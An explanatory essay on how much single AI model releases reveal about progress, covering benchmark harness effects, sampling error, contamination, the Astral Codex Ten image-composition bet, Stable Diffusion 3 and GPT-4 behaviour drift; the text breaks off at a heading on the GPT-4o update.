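# Judging AI progress from individual model releases: benchmarks, open-weight models and user experience

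## What a model release shows, and how much one release can tell

An artificial intelligence model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training the model on text, images or other data. A language model continues a text, and an image generator turns a written description into a picture. A developer releases a model by making it available to others as a product such as a chat application, through a programming interface that other companies' software can call, or as a file of weights to download. A model is open-weight if anyone can download and run its weights, and closed if they stay on the developer's servers.

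The leading developers release new models every few weeks or months, and each release prompts judgements about AI as a whole. Some observers see a high test score and conclude that progress is fast. Others use the same model for an afternoon, find it much like the last one and conclude that progress has stalled. Investors, regulators and researchers act on these conclusions, so it matters how much evidence a single release provides. That depends on what someone measured and how surprising the result would be if the opposite conclusion were true.

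### From weights to product

Most people use a model through a product that the developer has built around the weights. Each conversation starts with a system prompt, which contains instructions that users do not normally see and sets the model's tone and limits. A router may send easy questions to a small, cheaper model and hard ones to a larger, slower one. Tools let the model search the web or run code. The harness, which some researchers call a "scaffold", is the software that connects these parts. It manages the text the model receives, carries out its tool calls and runs it in a loop until the task ends. The developer can change any of these parts overnight, or replace the weights, without changing the product's name.

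One widely used coding benchmark clearly shows the effect of the harness. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one made up of 500 real software issues from 12 open-source Python projects, which professional developers had screened for clear wording and fair tests. The model gets the text of an issue and the project's code, which it must edit. The edit counts as a solution if it passes automatic tests that the model never sees.

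OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier benchmark related to this one, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found a similar spread with Devstral-2, a much newer open-weight model. With the same weights, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified in their own minimal harness and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a harness with more features. Someone who saw only one score could not have guessed the other.

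In most debates about progress, capability means what a model can do when it is prompted and equipped well. This can differ greatly from what it usually does on an ordinary attempt, even with the same harness. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2 ten times on every task. It solved an average of 63.5% of the tasks in a single attempt, and they estimated that with five attempts per task it would solve 76.2% at least once but only 49.1% every time. The higher figure is the one to use when judging whether the model could ever solve a problem, and a better harness might raise it further. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) also separates capabilities from propensities, such as risk-seeking, and proposes a measurement model in which extra capability never lowers the chance of success on a task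 but too much of a propensity can.

A capability claim that omits the test set-up is a claim about only one configuration. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) make this point about academic research, having identified 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluate language models. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering, but only 21.2% of the full-text articles on such models disclosed whether it was on. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The tested models also trailed the most capable models available at the time by a median of 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. That figure relies on estimated test dates. Among the 746 papers that state the date and test a model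 with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points.

### Scores, weights and impressions

Benchmark scores usually arrive first, in the developer's own announcement. They are easy to compare, but the developer has chosen which tests to show, which harness to run them in and how many attempts to allow. Independent testers repeat some of the tests later. Once the best models all score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer separates them, which is known as saturation. Rankings built from users' votes between two anonymous answers are partly a benchmark and partly a measure of taste.

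When a model's weights can be downloaded, outsiders can test it themselves and don't have to trust the developer's reported results. Anyone with enough hardware can fix the exact version, choose the test harness, run a test as often as their budget allows, and look for signs that the model has memorised parts of the test.

Users also form impressions of a model, which are judgements based on using it, without a scoring rule or a comparison group. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about this practice, which users call vibe-testing. Of the respondents, 82% had done it, typically by comparing two models' answers side by side on tasks from their own work, and 86% had at some point used a model that felt significantly different from what its scores suggested. The most common criterion was correctness (92%), followed by clarity (59%) and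 fit with the user's workflow (41%). The respondents came from social media and nearly all were technical people. The 86% figure is also weak evidence of how often scores and experience diverge, because it includes anyone who had met such a model even once.

Another experiment in the same paper gives one reason for the divergence. The researchers rewrote problems from two coding benchmarks to suit invented users, then had language models judge which of two answers each user would prefer. When they compared GPT-5.1 with the small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B for an imagined beginner, one model's share of wins rose from 3% on the original prompts to 77% on the personalised ones. Rewording the prompts with no user in mind raised it only to 6%. The judges were models, not beginners, so the swing might be a different size with real beginners. Still, two careful users can disagree about a release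 without either being wrong, and both can disagree with a benchmark that measures only whether the code runs.

### How many tasks it takes

Even a fair test on the right tasks leaves sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. What one wants to know is the model's success rate on the whole pool, and the standard error is the typical distance between that rate and the score on the draw. For tasks with a right-or-wrong result it is

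SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the score and n the number of tasks. A model that solves 80% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, so from about 76.5% to 83.5%. For a user who tries the same model on 20 tasks the standard error is 9 points.

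Telling two models apart takes more data, since both scores are uncertain. Suppose one model's true success rate is 80% and another's is 85%, and that each works on its own random set of tasks. To find the difference 80% of the time (the power of the test), while raising a false alarm in only 5% of comparisons between equal models (the significance level), one needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900 tasks per model.

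Users form first impressions from far fewer than 900 tasks. With 20 tasks each, the worse of these two models would tie with or beat the better one about four times in ten. When the success rates are as far apart as 20% and 80%, about a dozen tasks are usually enough to tell which model is better. This is why users can correctly recognize within an hour that a model has gained an entirely new ability, but can't reliably rank two good models.

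Running both models on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed. Both models tend to fail hard tasks and solve easy ones, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the luck in the choice of tasks. Only tasks that one model solves and the other fails help to decide between them. If the successes of the 80% and 85% models were unrelated, 29% of tasks would be of this kind, and the comparison would still need 900 tasks. If only 15% are, about 460 tasks are enough. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found, as a rule of thumb, that the variance of the paired difference is close to p(1 − p), roughly half of what independent samples would give. The rule fits SWE-bench Verified well. By that rule, 500 tasks with one attempt each can reliably detect a gap of about five points, so a lead of two or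 three points at launch is too small to detect reliably.

Repeating a benchmark run averages out variation in the model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the error from the choice of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that the score of an unchanged model in an unchanged harness varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten runs. Scores varied even at temperature zero, which in theory removes randomness from a model's output. According to their power analysis in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 runs and a one-point gain about 36. By the formula above, Devstral-2's 63.5% has a standard error of 2.2 points, while its ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.1. Since variances add, the choice of tasks contributes about 1.9 points, which more runs on the same 500 issues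 would not reduce.

The true uncertainty is probably larger still. Related questions, such as several about one passage, provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test. The 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects, so its standard error probably needs some correction too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

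### What a release should do to a belief

Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. In its odds form, for evidence E and two rival views, that progress is fast or that it is slow, it reads

P(fast | E) / P(slow | E) = P(fast) / P(slow) × P(E | fast) / P(E | slow).

The odds that progress is fast rather than slow, after seeing the evidence, equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if progress is fast divided by its probability if progress is slow. Someone has to define "fast" and "slow" in advance, because otherwise the likelihoods are easy to skew afterwards.

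Suppose an observer considers fast and slow AI progress equally likely (odds of 1), and a developer announces a model with favourable scores. If such an announcement is 95% likely when progress is fast and 90% likely when it is slow, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.90 = 1.06, and the observer's belief in fast progress rises from 50% to about 51%. These numbers are invented, but they are close together because a developer that picks its own benchmarks will find some favourable ones whether progress is fast or slow.

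Now suppose the same observer sees a good result on a held-out test, whose questions and answers the developer never had. If this result is 60% likely under fast progress and 20% likely under slow progress, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the observer's belief in fast progress rises from 50% to 75%. About twenty favourable launches of the first sort would be needed to move the observer as far, even if each were independent of the others. Announcements that share the same benchmarks and incentives are not independent, so they would move the observer less.

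When announcements almost always contain good news, they are informative mainly when it is missing. In the launch example, if favourable scores are 95% likely under fast progress and 90% likely under slow progress, their absence is 5% likely under fast progress and 10% likely under slow. A launch without them should therefore lower the belief in fast progress from 50% to 33%.

Sample size affects the same likelihood ratio. Suppose the new model's true success rate is 85% if progress is fast and 80% if it is slow. If a user sees the model solve 17 of 20 tasks, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and the probability of fast progress rises from 50% to 54%. If a tester sees it solve 425 of 500, which is also 85%, the ratio is about 66, and the probability rises from 50% to over 98%. The larger ratio assumes that the 500 tasks were new to the model.

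### When the test is in the training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. A contaminated model can score well by recall, so a high score is likely whether or not the model has improved, which brings the likelihood ratio back towards 1. Contamination happens easily because developers train on text from the internet, where most benchmarks can be found. When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, it warned that models had probably seen the underlying public code, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed". Tuning to a test is subtler, because the developer trains on similar problems, or on the answer format that the scoring rewards, without using the test items themselves. This raises the score by more than it improves the general skill.

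*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measures contamination in four open-weight base models, which have completed the first and largest stage of training but have not yet been made into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models wrote out further questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers, none of which were in the input. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, its options or context, and the reference answer all matched. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, in one case including a spelling mistake from the original. The researchers then rescored the models on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

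| Base model | Average score | With leaked items marked wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |

After the correction, ERNIE falls from first place to last. The correction is harsh, since the model could presumably have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. Its HumanEval score drops from 100% to 3.66%, which should not be taken as a measure of its programming ability. The adjusted average is better read as the part of the score that detected leaks cannot explain. It may still be too high, because a model may have memorised items that this probe missed. The reproduced text also does not show whether anyone put the tests into the training data on purpose.

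The evidence for tuning is less direct. Using a comparison devised by Gavin and Justin Lo, the same researchers ran two finished models on 89 coding tasks and on altered versions with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Part of each drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) reports this problem on one of its benchmarks, where rewording the questions lowered even clean models' scores by about 21 points.

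Xiao and Cheng also give a reason not to dismiss every ranking. They compared models' accuracy on original and paraphrased questions from four older benchmarks. In small models deliberately trained on the test questions, the leak added about 19 points, after correction for the difficulty of the paraphrases. Yet 47 public models ranked almost identically on the original and paraphrased questions, and none moved by more than three places. Contamination that all models share raises every score without changing the order. However, the 47 models are from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and ERNIE shows that a ranking can mislead when one model has absorbed far more of the tests than its rivals. A stable order also doesn't show how far the newest models have advanced over those of a year or two ago. Newer models have had more opportunity to train on a public test, so contamination may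 account for part of their lead.

Outsiders could examine ERNIE in this way because Baidu had published the base weights. Developers of closed models rarely offer that access, so the better check for those models is a test written after training ended, with the answers withheld from the developer.

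## Image generators: Stable Diffusion 3 and the five-prompt bet

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image generators would master compositionality by June 2025. Compositionality means combining the parts of a description correctly. In a picture of an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the lipstick should be on the fox, but OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which had just come out, sometimes put it on the astronaut.

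In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander described a familiar cycle in which a developer shows off a new model, and a critic then finds trivial tasks that it fails and argues that they need true intelligence. He expected better models to manage the scenes in the bet too, perhaps within months. Vitor thought that drawing them required an internal model of the world, and that a real solution was about as hard as building a general human-level intelligence.

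They agreed on five scenes:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space with a lipstick-wearing fox in their arms
- in pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

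On 1 June 2025 they would make ten images for each prompt with the best available image generator, which Alexander could choose. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one image was correct in every detail. If the two disagreed, the essayist Gwern would decide.

This rule measured a generator's best output. If each image is independently correct with probability p, the chance of at least one correct image in ten is 1 − (1 − p)^10, which reaches one half at p = 6.7%. A generator that got each scene right only one time in fifteen would therefore have had an even chance of winning.

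### A victory claimed too early

Three months later, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had passed three prompts. By his own scoring, Parti, another Google model, had passed two, and DALL-E 2 and the first Stable Diffusion had passed none. Parti got a third scene right in its eleventh image, but only the first ten counted. Imagen did not generate people, so Alexander replaced the humans in the prompts with robots, and he accepted one robot as a farmer because it wore a hat.

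Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate AI output, asked ten of its raters to judge the same images. Only the cat prompt clearly passed. The raters split five to five on the best llama picture, in which some saw a globe instead of a bell. None of them recognised a farmer. Raters who described the pictures without seeing the prompts didn't mention lipstick, a cathedral or a bell on a tail. Alexander knew what each picture was meant to show, which probably made the details easier for him to find. He withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

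Forecasters were too optimistic as well. The 85 people who answered Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) put the chance at 90%. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (2024), Edwin Chen of Surge AI reported the test that settled the question. He had five raters judge ten images per prompt from each model. DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine images and the farmer in two, but failed the other three prompts every time. Midjourney failed in all 50 of its images.

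In December 2024 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, judged that Google's newer model had drawn four of the five scenes correctly, with only four images per prompt. Alexander, apparently judging the same images, counted three. He let the bet run to its end, and on 1 June 2025 a reader generated the final images with GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted that the ball in one picture was red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

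| Date | Generator | Scenes passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Chen |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

The parties fixed the prompts and the pass mark in 2022, so Alexander could not swap the llama for an easier animal after seeing Imagen's attempts, and Vitor could not ask for more complicated scenes once GPT-4o had drawn the agreed ones. They did not specify how to judge the pictures, and the early dispute was about this. Vitor also complained that Alexander had changed the terms to suit Imagen and announced results without consulting him. Alexander apologised for this in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*.

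### What five prompts cannot show

Five correct pictures in five tries rule out a poor generator but reveal little about how good the generator is. One that succeeds 55% of the time would get all five right in about one of every twenty sets, and one that succeeds 99% of the time would nearly always do so. The bet also covered only one level of difficulty. GPT-4o still made mistakes when Alexander asked it for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a set headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth.

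The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, had stayed out of the bet because he thought it a bad one. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he granted that Alexander had won on the agreed terms and that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2, but he objected to the larger claim that AI had mastered compositionality. He argued that the prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, or a developer could have produced training pictures to fix those failures. He also argued that one can infer little about a model's mechanism from a few outputs. He wrote a new prompt describing five characters on a stage, among them a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and GPT-4o failed it four times in a row. Marcus predicted that such counterexamples would still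 be easy to find at the end of 2027.

Alexander replied in the open thread that his post had already admitted failures on harder prompts. He wrote that the contamination argument was new, but that it was trivial to show that GPT-4o succeeded on other prompts of about the same difficulty. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten had tried altered versions of older failures. ChatGPT correctly drew stacked coloured blocks and a horse riding a cowboy, but made many errors when drawing a woman writing left-handed and wearing a watch set to 3:20.

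Alexander has the stronger argument on contamination, partly because of an example Marcus reported. GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub with a blue frisbee and a red basketball on top of it. That scene is as odd as those in the bet but was not one of its prompts, so memorised prompts would not explain the result. Marcus is right that the bet did not establish mastery, since he found half a dozen failures in less than an hour. The bet supports the narrower conclusion that generators went from failing scenes with a handful of related parts to drawing them routinely within three years.

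### Stable Diffusion 3 and its smaller release

Stable Diffusion 3 raised a different problem, because most people did not try the version with the best published results. Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion family of open-weight image generators, had trained several sizes. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) reported in March that the largest, with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.74 on GenEval, an automatic benchmark that checks whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for. DALL-E 3 scored 0.67, although it was better at positioning objects relative to one another (0.43 against 0.33).

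The paper also reported a comparison in which human raters saw pairs of pictures from two models and chose the one that followed the prompt better, looked better, or spelled the requested text more accurately. The 8-billion-parameter model beat the leading open and closed models of the time on all three criteria.

In June 2024 Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which has 2 billion parameters. Users soon posted pictures it had generated of people with missing, extra or fused limbs. The most memorable showed people lying on grass. When the company announced Stable Diffusion 3.5 that October, it conceded that Medium had not fully met the company's standards or users' expectations. The March results were a poor guide to the June release. A similar problem arose a year later with Meta's Llama 4, whose leaderboard score came from a version that Meta did not release.

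Users and commentators offered three explanations for the poor reception: the model was too small, Stability AI had filtered its training data too strictly, and the licence was too restrictive.

Size made some difference. Esser and colleagues tested both sizes at the same resolution, before any tuning on human preferences, and the 2-billion-parameter model scored 0.62 on GenEval against 0.68 for the largest. Preference tuning then raised the largest model's score to 0.71, and a higher resolution raised it to the headline figure of 0.74. So size accounted for only half of the 12-point gap between 0.62 and 0.74. The researchers also found that larger models had lower error on held-out images, and that lower error correlated with better human ratings. None of these results measures how often a model draws a deformed body.

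Esser and colleagues stated that they removed sexually explicit images before training at scale. Many users suspected that this also removed much of what a model needs to learn anatomy, which is plausible because people lying down appear in many such pictures. The filter's effect on how the models draw bodies has not been documented, and a proper test would compare two models that differ only in the filter. The paper describes the same filtering for the whole project, and the largest model still won its human comparisons, so filtering alone is unlikely to explain the contrast between it and the smaller model. But those comparisons did not assess human bodies separately, so they don't rule out that the filter harmed anatomy.

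Stable Diffusion 3 drew anger for its licence as well as for flaws in capability such as deformed limbs. Commercial users had to pay, and Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, temporarily banned the model because its licence terms were unclear. In July 2024 Stability AI made it free for businesses with less than $1 million in annual revenue.

### How GenEval scores a picture

A later test of Medium shows how a benchmark could miss the deformed bodies. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses 553 short prompts in six categories: a single object, two objects, a number of objects, a coloured object, two objects in given positions, and two objects in different colours. An object detector trained on ordinary photographs first finds the objects and draws a box around each. To check counts, the software compares the number of confident detections with the number in the prompt.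 It works out relative positions from the centres of the boxes. To check colours, it cuts out each object, turns the background grey and passes the result to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A picture passes only if everything the prompt mentions is right, and the overall score is the average over the six categories.

This procedure doesn't check whether a person has two arms. If the prompt asks for a person and the detector finds one, the picture passes, and the detector will probably still recognise a person with an extra arm.

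GenEval worked well for its intended purpose when it was new. Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 human annotations on 1,200 images, and the software agreed with people 83% of the time, while people agreed with each other 88% of the time. They also reported that the detector was less reliable on overlapping objects and clip art, and that holes in an object could cause errors in the colour check.

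Two years later these weaknesses mattered much more. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had eight image generators make pictures for all 553 prompts. Three people judged whether each picture matched its prompt, and the majority decided. The researchers repeated the test on six of the generators with prompts rewritten to describe the same scene in more detail. Many image products now do this rewriting automatically. In total, the researchers collected 23,226 judgements.

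| Generator | GenEval score (%) | Human score (%) | Human score, rewritten prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 92.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 96.7 |

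Medium scored about the same on GenEval as the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5, and annotators judged that three quarters of its pictures matched their prompts. These results are compatible with users' complaints, because a picture can contain the right things and still be badly drawn. The annotators were also asked whether the objects were well formed, but the researchers included that question mainly to keep them from confusing quality with accuracy, and left the answers out of the analysis. The study therefore doesn't report how often Medium produced malformed bodies.

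The table also shows what Kamath and colleagues call benchmark drift. GenEval's scores were within about three points of human judgement for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the Google model nicknamed Nano Banana. GenEval's software had not changed, but newer generators produce pictures unlike those it was checked on, so it wrongly rejects more of them.

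This error made progress look slower than it was, whereas contamination usually makes it look faster. Between Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the GenEval score rose by 31 points and the human score by 51. The error also changed the ranking, since GenEval put Bagel above Gemini while people ranked Gemini clearly higher. Papers in the field often claim gains of two or three points over earlier models. Those gains are much smaller than the drift and close to the sampling error, because a score of 70% on 553 images has a standard error of about two points.

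Kamath and colleagues counted four generators as state of the art: Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. With rewritten prompts, all four scored between 94.8% and 96.7% by human judgement. GenEval had been saturated since about the release of Flux.1-dev in August 2024, though its own scores still seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement.

### Harder prompts

Kamath and colleagues' replacement has 800 prompts, each with three to ten elements (objects, properties, numbers or relations). A model that answers questions about images checks each element separately, and the method combines its answers. Human judges assessed half of the benchmark and found that the best generators got 85.3% of the individual elements right, but the best score for whole prompts was 35.8%.

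Simple arithmetic explains most of this difference. If a generator gets each element right 85.3% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete 62% of prompts with three elements and 20% of those with ten. The average over all lengths is 38%, close to the measured 35.8%. A generator with an ordinary error rate per element will therefore draw most short scenes correctly and fail most long ones. In the dispute between Marcus and Alexander, this means that Marcus's five-character stage does not by itself show that a generator lacks some necessary kind of understanding. However, generators had the most trouble with counting, spatial relations and actions such as one animal chasing another, so they may still have a more specific weakness.

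Later papers report similar trouble with the original GenEval. *EPIC* (2026), which proposes a way to make generators follow complex prompts, had GPT-5.5 review 227 of its pictures that GenEval had marked wrong, and GPT-5.5 accepted 190. GPT-5.5 is also a model and may be too generous. The review also did not check for bad pictures that GenEval had passed, but the result points in the same direction as the human study.

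On DPG-Bench, another automatic benchmark, the open-weight HiDream-O1-Image scores 89.83, ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2.0 at 86.90 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 at 85.98, according to results collected in *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026). The Boogu researchers, who develop an open model themselves, warn against concluding from these scores that open-weight image models have overtaken the best closed ones. They report GenEval and DPG-Bench only for reference because both differ substantially from what people prefer.

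Preference leaderboards avoid this problem by turning people's votes between two pictures into a ranking. But a voter who glances at two attractive pictures may not check whether the prompt asked for six birds or seven. Some newer benchmarks try to measure both visual quality and how well a picture matches its prompt. *DynEval* (2026), for example, scores the two together.

Chance also affects scores, because a generator draws a different picture each time it gets the same prompt. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that, with one picture per prompt, this alone typically shifts a GenEval 2 score by 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 points for FLUX.2-klein, a newer model. Averaging four pictures per prompt halves this variation.

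### When errors become hard to see

Early image generators made mistakes that anyone could spot immediately. Hands could have seven fingers, and shop signs could have made-up letters. One picture was enough to reveal such a fault, and a few pictures from the next model could show that it had been fixed. This is one reason image progress felt so fast between 2022 and 2025, and why Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's reputation collapsed within days.

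Written text is a good example of the change. The largest Stable Diffusion 3 model already won comparisons for spelling in 2024, usually on short phrases. In November 2025 Google released Nano Banana Pro, which it promoted for infographics and for readable text in several languages. Willison, a programmer and blogger, informally tests language models by having them draw a pelican. In April 2026 he showed a picture that someone had made in reply with OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 (Willison, 2026). In it, a horse rides an astronaut who is riding a pelican on a bicycle, with a police car in pursuit. The picture also included an unrequested but perfectly legible road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". The only obvious oddity was that the astronaut had gripping toes.

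A false number in an infographic looks the same as a true one, so a reader has to know the subject or look the number up. In *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, Marcus describes a labelled bicycle diagram from ChatGPT that impressed him until he noticed that it called the large rear gear a brake and that the label for a spoke pointed at nothing. He then asked for a tall tandem with a rack and panniers, and the image put the gear-changing mechanism inside the back wheel. Marcus took these mistakes as proof that the generator doesn't understand how the parts work. He also admitted that the average person couldn't draw such a bicycle either, and that only someone who knows bicycles would see everything that is wrong.

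Test makers have reacted by looking for harder tasks. *GenOlympiad* (2026), for example, uses prompts at the limits of what the best image models can do. For ordinary users, the difficulty is partly sample size, as it is with language models. By the formula for comparing two success rates, a user would need to check about 280 pictures from each generator carefully to tell 95% from 99%. Such an improvement removes four fifths of the errors, which matters a great deal to someone who publishes hundreds of diagrams, but an afternoon of trying the new model would probably not reveal it.

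## GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude: products that changed under the same name

People who use an AI product every day sometimes become convinced that the model has changed although its name has not. They have months of earlier answers to compare with, but they seldom repeat the same prompt, and they may just have noticed more of the model's flaws. Researchers or the developers later investigated four waves of such complaints, one about OpenAI's GPT-4, one about its GPT-4o and two about Anthropic's Claude. Something had changed each time, but the change was rarely a loss of ability.

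### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

By the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, was getting worse. OpenAI denied a rumour that it had weakened the model to cut computing costs. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were seeing more of the model's flaws as the novelty wore off.

That July, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* Both versions were still available through OpenAI's programming interface. They asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime and told it to think step by step. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called this a complete reversal in apparent accuracy.

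Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answers "prime" would get full marks and one that always answers "composite" would get none, though neither can tell prime numbers from composite ones. When they tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite".

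Chen and colleagues revised their paper in October 2023 and added 500 composite numbers of their own. If a share q of the test numbers is prime, the constant answer "prime" scores q and the constant answer "composite" scores 1 − q. With only primes these scores are 100% and 0%, and with half of each they are both 50%. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The revised paper's breakdown of right and wrong answers gives the scores for each half:

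| | 500 primes | 500 composites | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| Always "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| "Composite" only if the last digit is even or 5 | 100% | about 67% | about 84% |

The June version's results are very close to those of a model that always answers "composite". The March version did better than a model that always answers "prime", but it may not have needed much mathematics. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. About two thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5, so a model that used only the last digit would match the March score. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with factors below 30 to prevent such shortcuts, which probably explains why the March version looked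 so much worse in their test.

The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 used this shortcut, but Narayanan and Kapoor also read the March answers and found that the model typically listed the possible divisors and then said none worked, without doing the divisions. Chen and colleagues inspected eight March answers and judged the reasoning mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions, which is about what the last-digit rule would achieve.

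The revised paper contains better evidence that users had lost something. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. When the prompt included an instruction to think step by step, accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June, and the average answer shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10. Without the instruction, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%. Writing out the steps therefore made the March version more accurate, but the June version mostly didn't write them when asked.

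Narayanan and Kapoor argued that this kind of change affects behaviour but not capability. A model acquires its capabilities in months of expensive pre-training, which developers don't repeat, while cheaper fine-tuning regularly alters how it responds to a given prompt. In October Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) added that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same capability. This explanation is plausible for the happy numbers, because the June version did no worse than the March one when neither was told to show its work. But only a prompt that restored the 83.6% would establish it.

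The coding results fit their view well. GPT-4's share of directly runnable answers to 50 easy programming problems fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that display neatly in a chat window but stop the code from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed the tests, against 52% in March. With only 50 problems the gain is uncertain, but there is no sign of a decline. The June version also answered far fewer opinion questions and did much better at questions that required several pieces of information. Such large changes in both directions could easily break a user's working prompts without making the model weaker overall.

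### The GPT-4o update

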